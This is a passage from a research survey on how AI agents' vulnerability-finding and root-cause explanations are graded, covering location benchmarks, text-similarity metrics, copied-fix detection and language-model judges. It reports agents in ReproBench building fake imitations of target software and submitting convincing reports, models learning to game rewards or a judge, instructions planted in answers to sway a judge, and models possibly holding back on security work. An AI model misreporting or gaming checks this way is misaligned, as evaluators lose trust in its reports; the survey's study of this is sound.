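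In the third task, the agent receives the start and end of the vulnerability and only has to fill in the trace between them. The agents found between 31% and 54% of the intermediate steps, but at most 27% of the steps they named were in the reference. The highest edit similarity was 36.4%. Two correct descriptions of the same path can include different steps, which lowers these scores somewhat. Even so, the agents evidently often can't reconstruct what happens in between.

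### Searching with only a type of weakness

In VLoc Bench, the Vulnerability Localization Benchmark, the agent receives only a general description of a CWE and must name the files that the developer patch changed. Priyanshu and colleagues built 500 tasks from 290 repositories. They tested 27 models three times each and averaged the per-task F1 scores.

The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 0.229. For 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a correct file. Semgrep, a conventional tool that searches code for fixed patterns, scored 0.086, more than several large language models. GPT-5 scored 0.048, less than the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that safety training may make some models hold back on security work, so a low score may partly reflect reluctance. They left out Anthropic's models because of the cost.

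The scores understate how well agents locate the mistake, because the reference counts every file the developer's patch changed as correct. The median task has three such files. Suppose the mistake is in one of them and the developer changed the other two to match the fix. An agent that names only the file with the mistake has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. If the patch changed ten files, as many of the larger fixes did, the same answer has an F1 of 0.18.

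Scores were much lower for larger repositories. The average across all models was 0.598 for repositories smaller than 100 kilobytes and 0.058 for those larger than 10 megabytes. Across all models, the agent submitted no files in 59% of the imperfect attempts, most often because it had used up its 15 commands. Stronger models fail differently. GPT-5.5 submitted only wrong files in 46.4% of its attempts and used up its commands without an answer in 15.6%. Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) say in *Antares* that more commands would not help much. GPT-5.5 improved slightly when they doubled its limit to 30 commands, but did much worse with 100.

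Antares is a family of three small models that Vijay and colleagues trained for this task. Largely the same team at Cisco built both the models and the benchmark, and they report that the training repositories do not overlap with those in the test. They first trained the models on security and terminal use, then rewarded them for naming the right files in vulnerable repositories. The largest model has 3 billion parameters and scored 0.223. Its score differs from GPT-5.5's by 0.006, which is equivalent to three of the 500 tasks going from no credit to full credit.

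Priyanshu and colleagues also ran every model on the repaired version of each repository, where the right answer is to report nothing. The last column of the table gives the share of repaired repositories for which the model named no file.

| Model | File F1 | Precision | Recall | No file named after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 0.229 | 0.310 | 0.221 | 27.9% |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 0.298 | 0.219 | 3.4% |
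| Antares-1B | 0.209 | 0.268 | 0.221 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 0.226 | 0.186 | 58.2% |
| Antares-350M | 0.135 | 0.144 | 0.176 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.021 | 86.8% |
| Granite-4.0-1B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 100% |

Antares-3B named files in nearly 97% of the repaired repositories, largely because every repository in its training had a vulnerability and the reward discouraged it from declaring a repository clean. Some of these reports may be correct, because a repaired repository can contain other vulnerabilities of the same type. A good result in the last column is also ambiguous, because runs that ended without an answer count as correct. Granite-4.0-1B, the base model that Vijay and colleagues trained to make Antares-1B, got a perfect result this way, but it also found nothing in the vulnerable repositories.

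The smaller Antares models also show that an agent can do well in a location test with little reading. Between 87% and 89% of the commands that Antares-350M and Antares-1B issued were text searches, yet Antares-1B scored within 0.02 of GPT-5.5. The model may have recognised some flaws from the few matching lines a search can show, but it is at least as likely that it learned which files tend to contain a given type of weakness. Its answers are useful to someone deciding where to look first, but they are weak evidence that the model can explain a vulnerability.

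### Wrong reasons and valid alternatives

An agent could name the faulty comparison in pjsip but wrongly claim that the declared length is too large for its variable and wraps around to a small number. It would still get full marks for the file, function and line. A programmer who followed its explanation would switch to a larger variable, and the decoder would keep accepting attributes that are four bytes too long. Location metrics cannot detect this error because the agent's reasoning is not part of the answer.

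The less precisely an agent has to locate a flaw, the easier it is to be right by luck or habit. In one VLoc Bench task, the repository is a small JavaScript library for turning data into text, and the weakness is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script ends up in a web page. GPT-5.5 read `index.js`, searched it for code that escapes dangerous characters, then submitted the file as its answer and received a perfect score. It may have found the exact flaw, but it would have received the same score for submitting the file that looked most important.

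The opposite error is to mark a sound answer as wrong. If two functions handle a data format inconsistently, an agent that names the one the developer did not change gets no credit. RootSink can miss such alternatives even within the developer patch, because its builders stopped testing at the first hunk that prevented the crash. The comparison with PatchBench gives a rough idea of how often this might happen. An agent that named exactly the places in PatchBench's hand-curated patches would be scored as naming the wrong file for eight of the 22 tested sites.

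Evaluators can accept several locations for the same bug, as Nishimura and colleagues did, but they then have to change how they compute recall. In the Libjpeg bug, a null pointer check in either of two places is enough. If a grader requires both places, an agent that names one of them has a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, even though its answer is complete. The grader should instead count them as one location that the agent can name in two ways. Advisory recall in VulnGym works this way, since any one of an advisory's entries is enough, whereas entry recall and the F1 in VLoc Bench require every location in the reference.

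## Scoring answers by similarity to a reference

An agent can name the right line without understanding the mistake, so some evaluators ask for a written explanation and compare it with a reference text. The cheapest method is a program that measures how similar the two texts are. Researchers developed the best-known measures for machine translation and summarisation, where a good output usually shares many words with a good reference. But an explanation of a bug can share nearly every word with the reference and still be false.

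### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1 treats each text as an unordered collection of words. It calculates precision and recall from the words that the two texts share, and their F1 score simplifies to:

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference explanation for the pjsip bug is "the length check omits the header size". One agent answers "the length check includes the header size", which is the opposite. Both texts have seven words and share six, so this answer scores 12/14, or about 0.86. Another agent answers "four bytes of header are not counted when validating the attribute". This is correct and also gives the size of the header, but it has eleven words and shares only "header" and one "the" with the reference, so it scores 4/18, or about 0.22.

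ROUGE-L accounts for word order by replacing the number of shared words with the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. That length is still six for the false answer but only one for the true answer, because "header" comes before "the" in the true answer and after it in the reference.

BLEU looks for exact sequences of words. In its usual form, BLEU-4, it combines the precision for single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four:

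BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BP, a penalty for short answers, equals 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c the answer's. For short texts, evaluators sometimes count only single words and two-word sequences, as in *DesignQA* (2024), a benchmark on engineering documents.

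| Measure | False answer ("includes") | True answer ("not counted") |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.76 | 0 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0 |

BLEU-4 gives the false answer a score of zero only because the wrong word is in the middle of a very short sentence, so every sequence of four words contains it. In a longer text, the same error would barely lower the score. If a 100-word explanation copied the reference but replaced one verb with its opposite, its ROUGE-1 score would be 0.99.

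None of these measures gives "omits" more weight than "the", although the diagnosis depends on "omits". Shared jargon also raises the scores. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which compares machine-written peer reviews with human ones, suggests that some ROUGE-1 scores were high because the reviews used similar technical phrases, even though they stressed different strengths and weaknesses. Explanations of a bug probably have the same problem, since almost any account of the pjsip crash will mention a buffer, a length and an attribute.

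### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model produces to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Evaluators measure this with the cosine of the angle between vectors a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

DesignQA turns the model's explanation and the reference explanation into one vector each and compares them. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. BERTScore, a popular alternative, gives every token its own vector and pairs it with the most similar token in the other text. Precision is the average similarity between the answer's tokens and their best matches, recall is the same average for the reference's tokens, and F1 combines the two.

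Embedding-based metrics give credit for paraphrases, so the true answer about the four bytes would probably score higher than it does on ROUGE. *Do Chase Your Tail!* (2024), which fills in missing parts of vulnerability descriptions, uses BERTScore for this reason. But "omits" and "includes" occur in similar sentences and can have similar vectors, and the rest of the false answer is identical to the reference, so the false answer could easily still score higher than the true one.

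*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites Deutsch and Roth's finding, from work on summaries, that many similarity measures capture overlap in topic much better than overlap in information. This is a serious weakness for root-cause analysis, because a right and a wrong diagnosis of the same crash have the same topic.

### Similarity scores and expert ratings

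No published study seems to have correlated similarity scores with expert ratings of vulnerability explanations. The closest is *A Study on Vulnerability Explanation Using Large Language Models* (2025), in which Germano and Duarte gave six models 170 pieces of vulnerable Java code along with the type of weakness. They asked why each vulnerability existed, what danger it posed, how an attacker could exploit it and how to fix it, then compared the answers with GPT-4o's using BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore.

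The six models' BERTScores differed by at most 2%, too little to rank them. Part of the similarity may come from the prompt, which included MITRE's description of the weakness and so gave every model the same vocabulary.

Germano and Duarte also rated the explanations of five vulnerabilities by hand, on a scale from 1 to 5. The six models averaged between 2.7 and 3.6. CodeGeeX4, whose answers were the most similar to GPT-4o's, came third with 3.2. GPT-4o's reference answers averaged only 3.9, so a better answer could get a lower similarity score because it differed from the reference. Germano and Duarte did not calculate a correlation between the ratings and the similarity scores, and five cases are too few to estimate one, but they concluded that the three measures were inadequate for the task.

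*CRScore* (2024) compares automatic scores for code review comments with human ratings. The rank correlations for BERTScore and ROUGE-L were mostly between 0.05 and 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation may well be higher for root causes, because an explanation of a known crash has a narrower range of correct answers than a review comment, which can raise any of several valid points about the code.

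The missing study, which would check similarity scores against human ratings, wouldn't be hard to do, because researchers already rate explanations by hand. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers each rated 420 explanations, 210 from each of two models. One reviewer rated 205 of GPT-5.4's explanations as fully correct and the other rated 209, which leaves almost no errors for a similarity score to detect. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B's explanations would be more useful, since the reviewers rated only 122 and 138 as fully correct. Someone would still have to write reference explanations to compare them with.

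Without such a study, a threshold for a "good" score has little basis. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) cites suggestions that a BERTScore above 0.6, or a BLEU-4 or ROUGE-L score above 0.4, indicates very good performance, though it calls all of these measures weak proxies for quality. The false answer about pjsip counts as very good by the ROUGE-L threshold. The models in Germano and Duarte's study had average BERTScores of roughly 0.9 and BLEU scores below 0.1, so their explanations would count as very good by BERTScore but far from very good by BLEU.

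Researchers who diagnose outages and faults in deployed systems have run into the same problem. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports similarity scores but also sorts the answers by hand, separating those that match the reference precisely from those that leave out specifics or add false facts. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on software for heavy vehicles, argues that similarity to a reference text cannot confirm a root cause. Its evaluation relies on code locations and on ratings by experts who know the fixes.

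### Comparing patches with the developer's

Evaluators can also compare an agent's patch with the developer patch. The strictest test, exact match, rejects any patch that isn't identical. CodeBLEU gives partial credit by adding up four scores, each with a weight:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_w + γ × Match_ast + δ × Match_df

BLEU_w is BLEU with more weight on the programming language's keywords, such as `if` and `return`. Match_ast compares syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program fit together. It is the share of the candidate's subtrees that also occur in the reference. Match_df compares data flow, meaning which values the program uses to compute which others.

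CodeBLEU accounts for code structure more than ordinary BLEU does, but it does not run the code. The corrected pjsip check rejects an attribute if `pdu_len < attr_val_len + ATTR_HDR_LEN`. Suppose one agent writes `pdu_len < attr_val_len - ATTR_HDR_LEN` and another writes `pdu_len - ATTR_HDR_LEN < attr_val_len`. With 12 bytes left and a declared length of 12, the first agent's condition compares 12 with 8 and accepts the bad attribute. It is worse than the original check because it also accepts a declared length of 16. The second agent's condition compares 8 with 12 and correctly rejects the attribute.

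If each name and operator counts as one token, both conditions share four of their five tokens with the maintainers' version. The wrong condition shares two of its four adjacent token pairs and the right condition shares one, so their BLEU-2 scores are 0.63 and 0.45. The wrong condition's syntax tree also has the same shape as that of the maintainers' version.

*PatchEval* (Wei, Zeng et al., 2025) criticises exact match and CodeBLEU for treating resemblance to a reference patch as correctness. Its benchmark has 1,000 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. Security researchers removed unrelated edits from each developer patch by hand, so that a comparison would not penalise an agent for omitting them. For 230 of the vulnerabilities, the benchmark also includes an environment for testing each patch with an attack and the project's functional tests.

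Wei and colleagues measured how often judge models agreed with the tests. The judges received the agent's patch, the developer patch and information about the vulnerability, and decided whether the fix was valid. They agreed with the tests on 76% to 81% of patches, which Wei and colleagues consider good enough for a cheap substitute when an approximate answer will do. They do not report how often exact match or CodeBLEU disagreed with the tests.

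That conclusion seems too generous, because most of the patches were wrong. A judge that rejected every patch without reading it would have agreed with the tests about as often:

| Model that wrote the patches | Patches that passed the tests | Agreement, GPT-4.1 as judge | Agreement, Gemini 2.5 as judge | Agreement if every patch were rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 of 230 | 81.14% | 77.19% | 81.30% |
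| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 of 230 | 76.32% | 77.63% | 77.39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 of 230 | 80.35% | 79.48% | 80.87% |

The judges agreed with the test results only a little better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 across the six combinations of judge and patch writer. GPT-4.1 accepted 32 of its own patches. Its rate of agreement implies that only about 16 of those passed the tests, and that it rejected about 27 others that passed.

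One judge approved a patch for Grafana, a tool for displaying data, because it built a database connection more safely, but the patch did not compile because it used the `url` package without importing it. Judges also rejected working patches that looked different from the developer's, which is the same kind of error that exact match makes. Both judges are 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

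### Detecting copied fixes

Similarity is better suited to checking whether an agent copied a known fix, because evaluators then want to measure the resemblance itself, regardless of whether the patch works. Benchmarks built from public bugs need this check because the model may have memorised the fixes.

Shen and colleagues developed DiffBLEU for this purpose. A plain text comparison can understate how similar two fixes are, which they illustrate with a bug in OpenEXR, an image library. The developer patch adds a boundary check and an error message. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added the same check in the same place with the same return value, but wrote a different comment and error message and also changed a loop bound.

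DiffBLEU adapts CodeBLEU to patches:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(Δr, Δc) + 0.3 × BLEU_w(Δr, Δc) + 0.2 × Match_ast(Cr, Cc) + 0.2 × Match_df(Cr, Cc)

Δr and Δc are the lines that the developer and the agent changed, respectively, and Cr and Cc are the relevant code around those changes. Before comparing the lines, the program removes comments and replaces literal values, such as the text of an error message, with placeholders. It also keeps added tokens separate from removed tokens, so that deleting a check does not look like adding one.

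Shen and colleagues treat a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. Similar changed lines alone cannot reach that threshold, because the two terms that compare them add up to at most 0.6. If the surrounding code matches perfectly, the changed lines still need an average score of about 0.58 to reach it.

To choose the threshold, three security researchers compared 100 patches written by the model Kimi K2.6 with the developers' patches and decided by majority vote which were substantially similar. On a second sample of 100, DiffBLEU flagged no patch that the researchers considered different. Of the patches it did not flag, 1.1% were similar. If that is one patch, the claim of no false positives is based on only the 5 to 13 patches that DiffBLEU flagged. The researchers also judged only similarity, and nobody knew which patches the model had remembered.

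Shen and colleagues then applied DiffBLEU to the 300 repair tasks in SEC-bench. In one condition, a model received the code that the developer had changed, including the enclosing function, and had to write a patch without access to the repository or any way to test the patch. In the other, an agent using the same model could search the whole repository, compile the program and replay the crashing input. The table shows the share of patches that scored above the threshold.

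| Model | Given local code | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the score rises from 11% to 25% because agents see more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix. The increase could also arise because an agent that can read more code and test its work should produce more correct patches, and correct patches often look alike.

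When a model's patch matches a short reference fix, the match doesn't prove that the model memorized it. In CVE-2024-6257, an example from PatchEval, a program passed a web address to the version-control tool Git, which could treat an address starting with a dash as a command option. The fix inserts `"--"`, the standard marker for the end of the options, before the address in two places. Gemini 2.5 produced exactly this patch. The fix may have been in its training data, but a competent programmer given the vulnerable functions and a description of the flaw would quite likely write the same thing. Short fixes are common. Of the 230 patches that Wei and colleagues could test, 59 have at most five changed lines.

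To estimate how many fixes an agent remembers, one needs to know how often it would match a fix it had never seen. Nobody has measured this rate. If it were 15%, and the agent always reproduced a fix it remembered, a match rate of 25% would mean that the agent remembered about 12% of the fixes, since 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.15 is about 0.25.

The best available evidence that some of the matches on SEC-bench came from memory is from PatchBench, where Shen and colleagues moved old bugs into newer versions of the software and rewrote the code around them. At most 1.4% of the three agents' patches scored above 0.75 there, although the reference patches fit the rewritten code, so an agent could still have matched them by working out the same fix itself.

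However, besides the rewriting, PatchBench also differs from SEC-bench in where its bugs are fixed. All the fixes are outside the crash stack, which makes the bugs harder to locate, and about 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed entirely different places. A fairer test would give agents the same bugs before and after the rewriting. Evaluators could also use bugs that developers fixed after the model's training ended, or ask engineers who have not seen the fixes to write their own and count how many match the developers' fixes. Shen and colleagues do not claim to have identified what the models saw in training.

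DiffBLEU removes comments and literals, which helps it find copies that the agent has reworded but also discards some of the best evidence of copying. Two programmers may independently write the same length check, but they are unlikely to choose the same odd wording for an error message or make the same spelling mistake in a comment. An evaluator who wants to know where a matching patch came from should restore the comments and literals and read the two patches side by side. A copied patch was not necessarily memorized, since the agent may have found the fix somewhere in its environment.

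## Grading explanations with a language model

Grading an explanation of a vulnerability requires understanding both the explanation and the bug. Security experts can do this, and in VADER, a benchmark of vulnerability analysis, human experts grade every answer, with the explanation counting for 20% of the mark. But experts are slow and expensive, and even a small test produces a lot of text. In one 2026 experiment, five tools reported 912 suspected flaws in 50 functions. Evaluators therefore often use a judge model instead.

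### How a judge grades one answer

The 912 findings come from *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026). The paper's tool, CREED, uses a language model to list the assumptions a developer made in a function and check whether each one holds. In one example, PolarLearn's sign-in function returns the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password, to keep attackers from learning who has an account. But it hashes the password only if the account exists. Hashing takes time, so an attacker can tell from the response time whether an account exists.

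The grading works as follows:

1. The tool submits a list of findings. Each one describes a possible vulnerability, its root cause and the conditions under which it occurs.
2. The judge receives the findings together with the CVE description, the developer patch and the message that the developer wrote to accompany it.
3. The judge marks each finding as matched or unmatched. A match must agree with the evidence on both the cause and the conditions. A complaint that PolarLearn doesn't limit login attempts might be true, but it would not match.
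4. A program counts the vulnerability as explained if at least one finding matches. Recall is the share of vulnerabilities explained, and overhead is the total number of findings divided by the number of vulnerabilities explained.

The overhead measure is needed because a tool can raise its recall by reporting more findings. Liu and Böhme also ran each tool on the repaired version of every function, where a tool that had correctly explained the old bug should no longer report it. All the tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

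| Tool | Vulnerabilities explained, of 50 | Findings | Overhead | Explained, and no longer reported after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREED | 39 | 310 | 7.9 | 33 |
| LLM-Thinking (a security prompt with extended reasoning) | 34 | 384 | 11.3 | 26 |
| PrimeVul-CoT (a prompt for step-by-step analysis) | 27 | 141 | 5.2 | 27 |
| VulTrial (several agents debate the findings) | 21 | 69 | 3.3 | 20 |
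| RepoAudit (a checker for a few memory errors) | 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 1 |

LLM-Thinking ranks second on recall, but for eight of its 34 vulnerabilities, it also gave a matching explanation for the repaired code. An explanation that stays the same after the flaw is fixed probably wasn't based on the flaw. Without those eight, LLM-Thinking falls just behind PrimeVul-CoT, which never made this error.

### Right verdict, wrong cause

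A detection tool can correctly call a function vulnerable for the wrong reason. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to grade a tool's answer. Binary matching checks only whether the tool called the code vulnerable. CWE matching checks whether the predicted type of weakness is close, in MITRE's hierarchy, to the recorded one. In root-cause matching, a language-model judge checks whether the tool's analysis agrees with the CVE description, commit message and patch. If the cause is wrong, the answer counts as a false negative, the same as a missed vulnerability.

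The false explanation of the pjsip bug, that the declared length wraps around, counts as a success under binary matching, and probably under CWE matching too if the tool calls the bug a buffer overflow. It counts as a miss under root-cause matching, which is the only useful result for someone who wants to know whether the tool understood the bug. Li and colleagues found that binary matching greatly overestimates how well models detect vulnerabilities.

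It is less clear how to grade a finding that doesn't match the one known vulnerability, because the code may contain others. When a tool reports some other flaw in repaired code, Li and colleagues count the answer as correct, because the tool did not report the old bug. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on precision. Liu and Böhme instead treat every unmatched finding as a false alarm when they compute overhead.

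Liu and Böhme then checked by hand the first finding that CREED reported for each of the 50 functions. The judge had matched 23. Among the 27 unmatched findings, 14 described real vulnerabilities that the researchers had not been looking for, and developers had already patched 11 of these. The other 13 were false alarms. About half of the unmatched findings were therefore useful, so neither convention is close to accurate for this tool.

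### Separate marks for type, place and cause

A single verdict doesn't show which part of an answer is wrong. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has its judge grade three things separately: whether the model identified the vulnerability, whether it pointed to the relevant code, and whether its causal reasoning was sound. It uses these grades for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones.

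The researchers first tried two simpler rewards. When they rewarded the model for a correct yes-or-no verdict, it became worse than it had been before this stage of training, because lucky guesses received the same reward as sound reasoning. Rewarding the correct CWE label worked even worse. The model learned to call all code safe, since correctly identifying safe code is much easier than naming the exact weakness in vulnerable code.

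*From SFT to RL*, which has three of the same authors, gives a detailed rubric of this kind. A language model first writes a specification for each vulnerability, based on the CVE description, commit message and patch. The judge then compares the answer with the specification and computes a reward:

R = 0.4 × r₁ + 0.2 × r₂ + 0.4 × r₃

Here r₁ is 1 if the answer gets the type of vulnerability right and −1 if it doesn't. The location mark r₂ and the reasoning mark r₃ can each be 0, 0.5 or 1, and are meant to separate better from worse answers among those with the right type. An answer gets full marks for reasoning only if it explains both the root cause and its consequence.

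The pjsip answer that gives a wrapped length as the cause could get full marks for the type and, if it named the faulty comparison, for the location. Its reward would then be 0.6 with no marks for reasoning, or 0.8 if the judge gave half marks for reasoning because the consequence was right. In VADER, where the explanation is worth 20%, an answer with a worthless explanation could in principle still score 80%, while root-cause matching would give it nothing.

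Partial credit is useful in training, where the model has to learn which of several flawed attempts is closest to being right, but the total score alone is a poor measure of diagnosis. Li and colleagues use the weighted rubric as a reward and, by default, grade the final test with root-cause matching. This strict test requires a model to explain the bug in the vulnerable version and not report it in the repaired one. By a similar standard, VULPO's 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 22.6% of attempts, compared with about 7.5% for the model it was built from.

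Both studies use a judge for training as well as for the final test. *From SFT to RL* uses the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, for both by default. A model trained this way may learn what this judge accepts as well as learning about vulnerabilities, and either could raise its score on the final test. Grading the test answers with a different judge, or by hand, would show how much of the improvement is real.

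### Marks for the form of a report

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, publishes root-cause analyses in a standard format. *RAVEN* (Jamwal, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes reports in this format and tests it on 105 samples of code with memory errors. Two language models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each give a report four marks out of 10, for structure, factual accuracy, reasoning about the code and the quality of the proposed fix. The overall score is the average of all eight marks.

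A quarter of the score is therefore for following the template. Bad formatting is inconvenient, but it doesn't make a diagnosis less correct. In one configuration, Falcon-H1R-7B scored 6.14 for factual accuracy, 7.10 for reasoning and 6.98 for the fix. Its overall score was 7.29, so its mark for structure must have been about 8.9. Without that mark, its average would have been 6.7.

The judges also checked whether each fix addressed the root cause and had valid syntax. Jamwal and colleagues counted a fix as successful if it passed both checks with both judges, and the average success rate was 54.21%. The abstract of *RAVEN* calls this figure an average quality score, which is easy to confuse with the marks out of 10. A compiler could have checked the syntax with certainty. Requiring two judges to agree should reduce how many bad fixes pass, but not by much if both judges tend to make the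 same mistakes. Jamwal and colleagues do not report checking any verdicts by hand.

### Marks that need evidence

A judge that reads only the final report has to rely on the agent's account of what it did. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how risky that is.

The agent receives only a CVE number for a flaw in a router, camera or similar device. It has to find the device's software, get it running on another computer and trigger the vulnerability.

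The judge awards up to 100 points for the work:

| Phase | Points |
|---|---|
| Gathering information about the vulnerability | 15 |
| Obtaining the device's software | 15 |
| Unpacking it | 15 |
| Identifying the vulnerable program | 15 |
| Running the real program | 20 |
| Triggering the vulnerability | 20 |

These points make up 80% of the overall score, and the agent's written plan makes up the rest. The judge must cite a file or a line in a log for every mark above zero. The agent gets no points for the last two phases if it used a substitute for the real program.

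In 204 of 450 runs (45.3%), the main failure was that the agent wrote its own imitation of the vulnerable program and attacked that. For one Xiaomi vulnerability, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the software was unavailable and built an imitation, while in the other run it found the software on the manufacturer's site. According to He and colleagues, the resulting reports were often coherent, with valid crash signals and correct attack syntax. A judge without access to the files could easily have accepted them.

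Giving credit for each phase shows where an agent got stuck, but it can raise the average score even when few agents trigger the real flaw. The average overall score was 51.1 out of 100, counting each model's best of three attempts, but only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and vulnerability earned near-full marks for triggering the real flaw. One run scored 24.5 without trying to download the software, and 13.3 of those points came from its plan.

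ReproBench also provides little information about root-cause analysis, because only 5 of its 100 points are for confirming that a program contains the vulnerable logic. In one run, the agent found the right software but made a typing error in its analysis script and never confirmed the flaw, so the judge reasonably gave it 1 of those 5 points.

### Comparing a judge with people

*Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues, 2025) used both human graders and a language-model judge. GPT-4o mini added a root cause and a suggested fix to each of 492 crash reports from eight Java systems. The direct method gave the model only the functions named in the stack trace, while the agentic method let it follow calls to other functions. Most of these crashes have nothing to do with security, but the grading problem is the same.

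The graders distinguished a complete root cause from a proximate one. If a program crashes because it used a null object, an explanation that covers only that fact is proximate. A complete explanation also covers why the object was null, for example because the program skipped a startup step under certain settings.

| Reports | Complete root cause, human graders (100 crashes) | Complete root cause, judge (492 crashes) |
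|---|---|---|
| Written by developers | 30% | 23.0% |
| Direct method | 46% | 34.4% |
| Agentic method | 58% | 35.2% |

The judge's figures are lower in every row, but the two samples differ, so the gap does not measure judge bias. The 100 crashes may have been easier to explain than the rest. Still, the agentic method's two figures differ by 23 percentage points, and a simple random sample of 100 would rarely differ that much from the full set, so the judge may well have been stricter than the human graders. Al Fahim and colleagues also ran the judge on the same 100 crashes, but they report only its overall agreement with the human labels, not its rate of complete root causes, which would show whether it was stricter.

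That agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.96 between the two human graders. Both figures appear to cover crash locations and repairs as well as root causes. Agreement on root causes alone could be lower, because the location was an easy item: the human graders found it in every report that the model had enhanced.

The choice of grader also affects the comparison between the methods. The human graders scored the agentic method 12 points higher than the direct one, while the language-model judge scored it less than one point higher, a difference of four crashes out of 492. The agentic method costs twice as much, and whether it seems worth the extra cost depends on which grades are used.

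Evaluators vary widely in how much they check their judges:

| Study | Judge | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Böhme | GPT-5.4 | Every accepted match, and 50 findings labelled blind | One false acceptance; agreement on 48 of 50 |
| Al Fahim and colleagues | Not named | 100 crashes | Kappa of 0.77 |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | GPT-OSS-120B by default | Several judges compared with human-verified results | Results vary between judges |
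| He and colleagues | Not named | Three example runs | No rate of agreement |
| Jamwal and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro | None reported | None |

### Where judges go wrong

Liu and Böhme's check is the most thorough. Two doctoral students in security each labelled the same 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their labels all agreed. The judge rejected two findings that the students had labelled as matches, and its other 48 verdicts were the same as theirs.

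Agreement of 96% is less impressive than it sounds because most findings do not match any vulnerability. The five tools produced 912 findings and explained 122 vulnerabilities, so a typical sample of 50 findings would contain about seven that the judge accepted. If the judge wrongly rejected another two, it recognised about seven of nine correct explanations, or 78%. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the students on about 41 of the 50. These are rough estimates from very few cases, but they show why evaluators should report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

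The judge is likely to wrongly reject a correct explanation that differs from the developer's. It has only one patch for reference, so an answer that blames another function or suggests a different repair looks like an error. Wei and colleagues found the same problem with patches, where their judges did little better than chance. Al Fahim and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a separate category for alternative repairs, and the human graders put 59% of the agentic method's repairs there. However, their example of an alternative is a null check where the program crashes, which may only hide the symptom, so a judge that accepts alternatives still has to decide whether they address the cause.

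Judges may also favour answers written by their own model family. Liu and Böhme avoided this by using an OpenAI model to judge Claude's answers, but they did not measure how large the bias would have been with a Claude judge. Al Fahim and colleagues do not name their judge, so it could have been GPT-4o mini, which wrote the reports. One could measure this bias by having judges from two families grade the same answers, with human labels for comparison. If each judge wrongly accepts more of its own family's answers than the other judge does, that is good evidence of favouritism.

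Fluent writing can mislead people as well as models. In a separate part of their study, Al Fahim and colleagues asked 16 programmers to debug crashes using either the original reports or the agentic ones. The programmers rated the agentic reports 4.66 out of 5 for explaining the root cause, although the human graders had found a complete root cause in only 58% of such reports. The programmers saw reports on only a few crashes, and those reports may have been better than average. But several programmers praised the clear structure, and a well-organised report can easily seem complete even if it gives only a proximate cause.

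The judge reads the agent's answer in the same prompt as its own rules, so an instruction in the answer to mark the finding as matched could change the verdict. This could happen unintentionally if the agent quotes a code comment that contains such an instruction. Jamwal and colleagues mention manipulation as an unresolved concern about judges, but they did not test their own judges for it.

Liu and Böhme rechecked every accepted answer by hand. This protects against wrong answers that the judge accepted because of fluent writing or planted instructions, but it doesn't recover correct answers that the judge rejected. ReproBench requires the judge to cite evidence, which also helps, although the agent wrote many of the cited files.

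### Correcting the score

If evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of correct explanations that the judge accepts. Specificity is the share of wrong explanations that it rejects. The judge's passes include the correct answers it accepts and the wrong answers it fails to reject:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

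Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

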